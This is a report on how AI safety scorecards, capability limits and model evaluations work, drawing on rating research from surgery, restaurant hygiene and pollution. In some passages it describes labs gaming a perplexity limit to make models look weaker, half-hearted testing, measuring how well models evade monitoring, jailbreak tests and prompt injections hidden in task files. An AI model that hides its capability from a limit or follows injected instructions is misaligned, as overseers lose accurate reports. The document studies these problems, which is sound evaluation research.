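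A recent arrangement could make some of those parts visible. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to going first. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The team of six has company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive details.

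In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

One company acted in public and its main rival followed within about a month, which looks like a race to the top. A White House accord could also explain the sequence, because companies had already promised in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic cites it as one of its reasons. Grades are a weaker explanation. In July the Index had advised Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange audits, but the October and November announcements came from other companies.

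How much outsiders learn from this access depends on what the companies allow to be published. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

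Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that trust in METR is misplaced because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The article appeared before the six evaluators started work. METR discloses that it works in a building that some AI company employees also use, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, of a kind that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

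Gyges is right about authority, since METR cannot stop a release, whereas the government bank examiners to whom Amodei compared the evaluators have legal authority. But access matters more than authority for the narrower task of finding out what a company does. Six people with internal tools could learn how many engineers work on safeguards and whether that number changed after a bad grade, which no one can learn by reading policies.

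### A forecast of gaming from inside a company

In late 2026 the two leading companies discussed a different kind of score, and an Anthropic executive forecast in some detail how AI companies would react to it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared measure of how far AI had advanced. He wanted companies to agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they help its competitors.

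Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means the later model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.1 equally likely fragments of text. Pachocki expects further important abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.

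Under such a limit, a company would want a bad score, because a better one would bring it closer to having to stop. A company gaming the score would make its model look weaker than it is.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but he listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Kaplan compared four of OpenAI's models, scoring their abilities on Anthropic's version of a public index:

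| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan's other two objections are predictions of reactivity. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he expects that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. He also expects companies to shift effort from pretraining, which the limit would cover, to reinforcement learning, which it would not, and he thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

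The measure also has a simpler weakness. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies cut text into fragments differently. If a model's total uncertainty is 1.2 per word, its loss per fragment is 1.2 when each word is one fragment but 0.8 when words average one and a half fragments, even though its predictions are equally good. Anthropic uses more fragments per word than OpenAI, so on a simple comparison it would seem much closer to any limit.

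Kaplan works for a competitor of the company whose idea he was criticising, but he also knows how people who train models would respond to a limit. His figures show that abilities rose at a constant loss when no limit existed, but not how much faster they would rise under one. Ivanov partly answers this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, abilities rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a limit on perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller if companies moved their best researchers to reinforcement learning, or larger if easy gains there soon ran out.

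Kaplan would rather track several things together: a model's abilities after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal also wants auditors inside the companies to check the results. A company could still game some of these measures, for instance by testing its model half-heartedly, but gaming all of them would be harder with an auditor present.

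Kaplan's forecast does not apply directly to safety scorecards, because companies have more reason to game a limit that could stop them from training a model than a grade that can only embarrass them. But the forecast suggests that a senior scientist at the top-ranked company assumes laboratories will move research towards whatever a measure leaves out.

### No unscored company to compare

Almost everything known about safety work at these companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic wrote the account of why its policy changed, and OpenAI's leaders described the cost of its pause. Neither company cites scoring as a cause, but a company would probably not disclose that it had changed its safety work to please a scorer, or that it had ignored one.

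Every leading developer has been scored, so there is no unscored one to compare them with. Mistral joined the AI Safety Index only in July 2026, but it had already been scored for transparency in 2024.

Researchers could instead compare kinds of work within one company. If the Index adds an indicator, as it did in July for responses to serious incidents, they could check whether the company moved staff and computing power to that subject from others it had given similar priority. Under its new policy, Anthropic has an officer whose duties include making sure that safety gets "sufficient resources", so the company presumably keeps these figures.

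## Measured effects of public ratings in other fields

Researchers who study hospitals, restaurants and factories have often had a comparison that AI researchers lack: similar organisations that nobody rated, or a sudden change in policy. They usually rely on a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change among the rated − change among the unrated

If deaths fall by 3 percent in a state that publishes ratings and by 2 percent in states that don't, researchers attribute the difference of 1 percentage point to the ratings. This method assumes that deaths would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups, and critics of these studies mostly dispute that assumption.

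### Report cards for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing the death rate of each hospital's coronary bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who had examined a patient knew more about that patient's condition than the state's statisticians did. Surgeons could therefore lower their published death rates by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

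Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for signs of both. They used insurance records for most elderly Americans who had a heart attack or a bypass between 1987 and 1994, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with the other states. They judged how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before treatment.

| Average hospital spending in the year before treatment | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
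|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

In the two states with report cards, patients going into bypass surgery became healthier relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients, whom hospitals have little choice about admitting, did not. This is strong evidence that surgeons were choosing easier cases.

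Heart attack patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack did worse after the report cards appeared. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points. The average for all heart attack patients was 9.4 percent. The death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the calculation and did not change significantly in the other. Healthier patients had more bypasses and benefited slightly. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

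Earlier studies looked only at people who had surgery and found that death rates fell. Dranove and colleagues found a fall of about one percentage point when they did the same, but they attribute it to healthier patients having surgery, not to better surgery. The published score improved while the sickest patients were getting worse care.

Doctors' own accounts fit these findings. In a 1996 survey, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypasses. *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (Narins and colleagues, 2005) reports an anonymous survey of New York cardiologists who perform angioplasty, a different procedure for blocked arteries. Almost 80 percent of those who replied agreed that published death rates had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients (Robeznieks, 2005). These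 surveys can't show how many patients doctors turned away, and doctors who resented the report cards had a reason to exaggerate the harm.

The main weakness of the 2003 study is that it covers only two states and at most four years of report cards. Something else that changed in those states at the same time could explain its results. When Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in costs was no longer statistically significant. The study could also miss later benefits, since weak surgeons might eventually give up bypasses while others improve. It did find one benefit in the short run, as the sickest heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them.

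Surgeons could choose their cases because most bypasses are not emergencies and the report cards covered only patients who had surgery. California and Wisconsin instead reported deaths among all patients with a given illness, whether or not they had surgery. Dranove and colleagues found no reliable evidence that doctors there avoided sick patients, and heart failure after a heart attack fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. These results are only suggestive because both states used cruder data and California's reports began in the last year of the study.

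### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Of these cases, Los Angeles County's restaurant grades most closely resemble a minimum standard that became a scorecard. County inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100 and could close one that scored below 60 twice in a row. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera film of filthy kitchens. A month later, the county voted to post the results in restaurant windows, starting in January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. A restaurant below 70 got a card with its actual score, so customers could now see a score of 65, even though it was high enough for the restaurant to stay open.

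Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the county's inspections from 1996 to 1998 and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Two differences in timing let them compare restaurants. Inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants got their first card months before others. Cities within the county also adopted the rule at different times, and restaurants could choose whether to display the card until their city adopted it.

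Average scores rose from about 75 to 90, but the grades explain only part of the rise. A change to the county's scoring rules in July 1997 added about 8 points before any restaurant had a grade card. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to compulsory display and 3.3 to voluntary display. Customers noticed the grades. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Afterwards, compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7 percent at A restaurants and 0.7 percent at B restaurants, and lowered it by 1 percent at C restaurants.

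Inspectors seem to have reacted to the cards too. An unusual number of restaurants began to score exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Some owners may have stopped improving once they could expect an A, but Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a fault to keep a restaurant from getting a B. Higher scores were therefore poor evidence of cleaner kitchens, so the researchers looked at hospital admissions and estimated that compulsory grades had cut those for food-borne illness by 20 percent.

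The illness finding was influential. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61 percent of the debates that *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified. The three researchers had believed the finding themselves. While planning a randomised trial of grades in the Seattle area, they realised that hospital admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20 percent fall would be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles result to find out why a fall had been detectable there.

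Ho and colleagues found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling by 1998, and they also fell in places that had not changed their grading. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the reported salmonella rate dropped by 41 percent that year, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues ran the original model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998, it produced much the same "effect" there.

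The original model also used other digestive illnesses, such as haemorrhoids and ulcers, as a second comparison because clean kitchens should not affect them. But it wrongly assumed that outside Los Angeles these illnesses followed the same trend as food-borne ones, when one was falling and the other rising. Ho and colleagues let the two trends differ and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. The changes below are in the logarithm of hospital admissions, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17 percent.

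| Change after January 1998 | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive illness | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The first difference minus the second is close to zero (0.02 before rounding). The original model, fitted to the same data, gave an estimate of −0.28, or a fall of about 24 percent.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, under the same title, that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the new rule might have affected neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Jin and Leslie still used data from 1995 onwards and so missed the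 peak of the outbreak. Adding two earlier years made the effect disappear.

The critics have the better argument, because the grades could explain the pattern only if they had helped Orange County at least as much as Los Angeles. The case against a health benefit isn't conclusive, though. The corrected model still shows a fall of about 18 percent when it uses the original list of illnesses and the whole of California as the comparison. That fall becomes small and statistically insignificant when the list includes campylobacter, one of the two most common bacterial causes of food poisoning.

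Nobody in this dispute challenged the findings on scores and revenue, and a later study supports the idea that diners use hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018) found that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12 percent at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. The quality of the scores is more doubtful. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

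Letting businesses decide whether to publish their grades also leaves gaps in the public record. Maricopa County in Arizona made grading voluntary in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade online. AI companies can similarly choose whether to answer a scorer's survey.

### Ratings of polluters

The American firm KLD rated large companies on their environmental records, mainly for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. KLD later expanded its coverage to companies it had never rated, and *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used the expansion as a natural experiment. An earlier version of the study, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covered more than 650 companies.

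*Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) summarises the finding that newly rated companies with poor ratings cut their emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The largest improvements came from companies that could improve cheaply. The paper gives examples of inexpensive reductions. One electrical manufacturer released less copper after reducing its margin of error in cutting wire from 10 to 7 percent. A chemicals firm had supervisors walk round every four hours looking for leaks. A factory that takes the easiest way to a better rating may therefore still pollute less, whereas an AI company can often improve its rating just by publishing a document.

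Unusually dirty companies may get cleaner even without ratings, so the comparison with unrated companies is reliable only if those companies started out about as dirty. A good rating may also do harm. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), in which researchers describe their study of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, reports that companies with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. Both findings could be true, since a company at the top has less to gain from further effort. If so, a scorer would need to monitor high-rated companies as closely as low-rated ones.

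Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's "concerns", the marks against a company, summarised its past record fairly well and helped somewhat to predict later pollution. KLD's "strengths", the marks in a company's favour, did not accurately predict pollution or violations. If AI scorecards work similarly, readers should learn more from a missing safeguard than from an impressive policy, but nobody has tested this.

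Sharkey and Bromley asked whether ratings also affect a company through its rivals. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, they tracked the yearly toxic emissions of companies that KLD began to rate between 2001 and 2004, and of companies that stayed unrated. When more of a company's peers were rated, its emissions often fell, sometimes even if it was unrated itself. How much they fell depended on the company's own rating and often on local regulation and competition. An unrated company might copy a rated one or expect to be rated next. However, the evidence is an association, and industries that attract raters may also attract regulators, which could explain some of the drop.

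If unrated companies react to other companies' ratings, researchers who use them as a comparison group will underestimate the effect of ratings. For example, a small AI developer that the AI Safety Index doesn't rate might write a safety framework because its larger rivals have, and a study that treated it as unaffected would miss this part of the Index's influence.

### Pressure on the World Bank's ranking

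The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Some governments reformed their laws to rise in the ranking. The bank ended the report in September 2021, after the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in its data.

The investigators concluded that senior officials had pressured the bank's staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition. At the time, the bank was asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. Staff changed some of the data, and China ranked 78th instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her own role. The bank's earlier review had also found irregularities in the 2020 data for Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

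The bank was ranking governments that it depended on for money, so the problem is clear even without a comparison group. We can't tell from this case how often rankers give in to such pressure. They have every reason to hide it, and this instance came to light only because the bank investigated itself. The Los Angeles inspectors who apparently rounded scores up to 90 had much less at stake, and may have just felt sorry for the owners.

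### When ratings improve the real outcome

The effects of public ratings seem to depend on whether outsiders can observe the real outcome, whether anyone acts on the grade, whether those rated can choose what counts toward the grade, and whether the ranker is independent. The table compares the three fields with measured effects and the two main kinds of AI scorecard on these four conditions.

| | Bypass surgery | Los Angeles restaurants | Polluters | Scores for AI companies' documents and conduct | Tests of AI models |
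|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe the real outcome | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| People act on the grade | Doctors did | Customers did | Probably investors | Not known | Not known |
| The rated cannot choose what counts | No | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly |
| The ranker is independent | Yes | Mostly | Probably | Mostly | Mostly |
| The real outcome improved | Worse for sicker patients | Unproven | Probably, at poorly rated companies | Not known | Not known |

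Only the pollution study offers fairly good evidence of a real improvement, so the four conditions are partly inferred from what went wrong in the other fields. Three fields are too few to show which condition matters most or whether a rating needs all four.

AI scorecards do best on independence. No AI scorer is known to have changed a grade under pressure, and none depends on the companies as heavily as the World Bank depended on its members. Smaller conflicts of interest do exist. SaferAI, for example, scored a framework it had helped write. Evaluators who work inside AI companies have a harder time staying independent, because a company that dislikes their conclusions can decline to renew their access.

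It is uncertain whether people act on the grades, since no buyer is known to have chosen an AI supplier because of one. But ratings can work even if customers ignore them. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), writing about hospitals, describe how a public report affects an organisation's reputation, which its managers want to protect. New York's surgeons reacted to report cards by changing which patients they accepted, which shows that a strong reaction isn't necessarily a good one. Some surveys, however, found that report cards had little influence on decisions about care.

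Buyers of AI may also want different things from a grade. A hospital and a software company may want quite different protections from an AI model, whereas almost every diner wants to avoid food poisoning. Phillip Leslie, one of the researchers who studied the Los Angeles restaurants, told Stanford GSB (2005) that a report card might not work as well for health insurers as for restaurants. Some people want the cheapest plan and others the best care at any price, so one grade would not mean the same to everyone. He also expected insurers to change their behaviour to suit the criteria, even where those criteria were wrong for them.

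AI scorecards lack an observable outcome to be checked against, at least for the severe risks that most of them emphasise. Deaths after bypass surgery can be counted within a known period, and there are enough patients for statisticians to distinguish a bad hospital from an unlucky one. New York announces only statistically significant differences from the state average, according to NBER's *Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality*. AI disasters are too rare for such comparisons. If the industry averaged two serious incidents a year, occurring independently, about 41 percent of years would have one or none by chance. A fall from two to one would therefore be almost no evidence of whether scorecards had helped.

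Tests of models come closer to measuring a real outcome, because an attacker who can defeat a model's safeguards in a test could probably defeat them outside it. But the tests still measure the safeguards rather than the harm they are meant to prevent, much as a kitchen inspection measures hygiene rather than illness.

Scorecards based on documents also let the companies being rated choose what counts. A surgeon had to turn away a patient to avoid a bad result, but an AI company can publish nothing about its weak points. Some scorers counter this by giving no credit for missing evidence. Outside testers have an advantage because they choose their own attacks, but they can usually test only released models.

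The California and Wisconsin report cards suggest a remedy, although the evidence for them is thin. Those states counted everyone with an illness, including patients no surgeon would operate on. A comparable AI scorecard would cover all of a company's most capable models, including those only its own staff use, and would record every serious incident, not just those the company chose to describe. Outsiders can't compile such a list from public documents. Compiling it would require a regulator that can demand records, or evaluators inside the company whose agreement lets them publish what they find.

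## Assessments designed to avoid a ranking

Some assessors have tried to measure AI without producing a ranking. The easiest method is to tell readers not to make one, but researchers turned the British list of 2023 into letter grades despite such a warning. Others have hidden the models' names, replaced exact scores with broad grades, or restricted how companies may advertise their results.

### Models named after colours

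Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published its first technical results in May 2024. It tested five models from major companies and anonymised them as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (AISI, 2024). It said its work gave no assurance that any model was safe or unsafe.

Readers could still compare the models, because AISI reported many results by colour. Purple beat human experts on some advanced biology questions. Green completed less than 10 percent of the short computer tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40 percent. Green also answered up to 28 percent of one set of harmful questions when nobody had tried to get round its safeguards, the highest rate of the four models AISI tested this way. When AISI used fairly basic attacks, all four models answered almost every question at least once in five attempts.

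The press referred to the models by colour. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* singled out Purple for its biology answers, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that nobody knew the models' names. Neither article linked a colour to a company. Because the models were anonymous, readers could compare them but not rank the companies that made them.

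The anonymity also prevented outsiders from holding a company to account. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings for its own model, so the company behind Green had a chance to fix the problem. But its customers couldn't ask whether it had done so, because they didn't know that the model they were using was Green.

Anonymity may have helped AISI keep companies' goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out at the time that AISI could access models only if companies agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. These five models were already in public use, but AISI also wanted to test models before their release.

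### The institute's move to named models

The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), now publishes many test results for named models. AISI's *Blog* lists joint tests with its American counterpart of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. Each report focused on one new model but compared its results with those of other named models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of tests on more than 30 systems, but its stated aim was to illustrate general trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

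AISI found that two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the effort experts needed to defeat their safeguards, but the summary of that report names neither model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the figure as an improvement between generations of models, and added that protection "still varies across companies". A buyer would want to know which companies offer more protection. Without the names, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference came from progress across the industry and how much from one developer taking more care than another.

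In 2026 AISI again compared models by name. In July it reported that GLM-5.2, the open model most capable of cyberattacks among those it had tested, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. That month AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent leading models. The press presented this as a contest, as in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

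A model that is worse at breaking into computers is less useful to criminals, so ranking last at this could be good for the public. The word "trails" makes sense in a headline about technical progress, but it could easily mislead a reader looking for the safest model.

AISI does not seem to have lost the cooperation of large companies by naming models. It extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. The companies may have negotiated what AISI can publish, but the argument that anonymity is necessary for access looks weaker than it did in 2024.

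### Joint tests with lettered models

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its third joint test concerned AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that results and capabilities were "not the primary focus", because the network wanted to learn how to test agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources states in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* that the aim was better methods, "not ranking models".

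One part of the exercise gave two agents, Model A and Model B, 158 tasks that involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The network ran the tasks in English and eight other languages. Each attempt either passed or failed. If a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only if it refused the whole request. If a harmless task came with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, the agent had to ignore the instruction without refusing the whole task.

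Pass-or-fail marking on a single task doesn't produce a ranking, but across 158 tasks it gives each model a percentage that can be compared. AISI reported these percentages. In its best language, Model A passed about 57 percent of the time and Model B about 35 percent. MOT passes and fails are also turned into percentages that can be compared.

Readers could also still compare the models, even though letters replaced their names. Seah and colleagues describe Model A as larger and closed, and Model B as smaller and open, so a reader might conclude that closed models are safer. Testing one model of each kind can't establish that, especially when the two also differ in size. The descriptions may also help people guess the names, since they list which of the tested languages Model B officially supports.

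### Disclaimers from NIST and the OECD

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and an accompanying Playbook of suggested actions. NIST writes that the Playbook is "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in ...", and organisations may borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like. But NIST also lets anyone reuse portions of the Playbook in their own guidance, so others can turn its suggestions into a checklist.

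ToolJunction's *NIST AI RMF Implementation Checklist for Engineering Teams* repeats NIST's warning but still provides a checklist, explaining that engineering, security, product and compliance teams find it hard to turn broad functions such as "govern" and "measure" into something they can maintain. Some buyers apparently want something similar. 7wData's *Using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* describes customers who ask suppliers for a statement of compliance, although nobody issues a certificate and the framework lets each organisation choose its own practices.

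These two websites are only examples, and a team that ticks off items for its own use has not ranked anyone. But one study that Wang and colleagues cite scored companies against a voluntary American risk framework. A disclaimer may still help a company explain why it skipped an item.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Organisations answer questions about the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD lists participants publicly with their logos, but its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. OECD staff check that every question has an answer but "will not assess or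 verify the substance of submissions".

Every participant must answer every question, so a scorer would have to judge the answers. That makes the reports harder to turn into a scorecard than METR's inventory, where a reader could count the missing elements. But the OECD does want people to compare the reports, and lists "comparability of risk mitigation measures" among the scheme's benefits. Identical questions make comparison much easier, including for a scorer.

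The OECD gives up verification, so an organisation can write a vague or flattering answer and appear beside one that has done the safety work. The OECD can remove an organisation only if it finds out that the organisation gave false information or acted against its own report.

### Broad grades from MLCommons

MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include many AI companies, tests chatbots with its AILuminate benchmark. The official test uses 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons gives each system one of five grades by comparing it with a reference made from two of the safest small open models. The thresholds in the table come from MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, and the last column assumes that the reference gives unacceptable answers 2 percent of the time.

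| Grade | Unacceptable answers | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 6% |

Broad grades hide some large differences and exaggerate some small ones. In this example, a chatbot that fails 2.9 percent of the time gets the same grade as one that fails 1.1 percent of the time, but one that fails 0.9 percent of the time gets a better one. A chatbot's grade can also change when the reference does. If better small models cut the reference's failure rate to 1 percent, a chatbot that still failed 2 percent of the time would drop from "good" to "fair".

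MLCommons calls "good" the minimum acceptable level of safety, but its scale has two higher grades for companies to compete over. MLCommons never set out to prevent all comparison, and it offers buyers "approximate standings in the field". In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) encourage developers to study the top performers. Peter Mattson, one of the project's leaders, told AIwire (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024) that he wanted grades a non-expert could "understand and reason with".

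The grades do avoid a precise order. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, four of the 15 systems in the first published results share the grade "very good" and are listed alphabetically. This is sensible, because the measurements could not support a finer ranking. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error for one system can span several grades, mainly because the software that marks the answers makes mistakes. It errs towards calling answers unsafe, but it marks the reference's answers the same way, which cancels out much of the error.

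MLCommons also controls advertising through its trademark. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to publish only official results and require it to state the version, language and date. Results "may only be compared against compatible AILuminate Official Benchmark results". A company that breaks the benchmark's rules risks a public correction, losing the right to use the trademark, or a permanent ban.

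These rules limit how companies compare themselves with rivals but don't forbid comparison. An advertisement could truthfully set one chatbot's "very good" beside a rival's "good". Companies may also combine results from several AILuminate tests into their own total, if they explain the method and don't call it official. The threat of a ban matters most to companies that want to use the grade, and probably very little to a journalist who wants to publish a table of grades.

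### The case for comparability

Some researchers think AI assessments are too hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI technical report, argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether a company's protections against biological misuse work, or to compare them with another company's. Each developer can choose tests that suit it, and a regulator who reads two reassuring reports can't tell which company has the better protections.

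The GovAI researchers want companies to report results on shared tests for each type of biological risk, and how easily an attacker can get around the safeguards. They want separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have weaker safeguards on one platform than on another. Companies would also report how often they block harmless questions, which Artificial Analysis already measures for its Safety Index. MLCommons leaves usefulness out of its grades and acknowledges that a system could do well by refusing to help.

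They sketch how to combine such results into "safeguard levels" that show whether protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. A level could serve as a minimum, for example in a law requiring protection against a determined amateur. Readers would surely also rank companies by level. That seems acceptable for a danger this serious, because the score would describe protections that outsiders can test, as FAR.AI's combined minimum standard and leaderboard does.

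The best objection to publishing a comparison is that attackers can use it to choose which model to try. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a compromise proposed by Canada's AI institute, in which evaluators would be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous test questions and details of successful attacks. Attackers would not get instructions, but they could still learn which model is weakest.

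The network that used letters for its models has moved towards comparability. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first guide to good practice, tells evaluators to mark every model's answers by the same criteria. They may word the questions differently for each model to see the best it can do. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so it leaves open whether to rank the models.

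### What each technique gives up

| Technique | Example | What it gives up | Evidence that it limits ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | AISI in 2024, joint tests | Public accountability | Fairly good for companies, poor for models |
| Pass or fail only | Tasks in the joint tests | Credit for exceeding the minimum | Poor once someone adds up the passes |
| Broad grades | MLCommons | Differences within a grade | Some, mostly from other fields |
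| Separate scores, no total | AISI in 2024, METR's inventory | A quick answer for non-experts | Poor if the items are easy to add up |
| Limits on advertising | MLCommons | Freedom to quote partial or unofficial results | None either way |
| Disclaimers | NIST, the OECD, the British list | Very little | Poor for NIST and the British list |

Anonymity has the most direct evidence behind it, but it works by hiding which company got which result, the information a buyer or regulator most needs. It suits exercises meant to improve the tests but is a bad choice when one company's safeguards are much weaker than another's.

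The evidence for broad grades is mixed. The broad tiers for lower-ranked American law schools had no significant effect on applications, but Los Angeles diners responded to letter grades, and restaurants' scores bunched at the minimum for an A. Broad grades probably make people pay less attention to tiny differences, but they give the organizations being graded a reason to push for scores just above the cutoffs.

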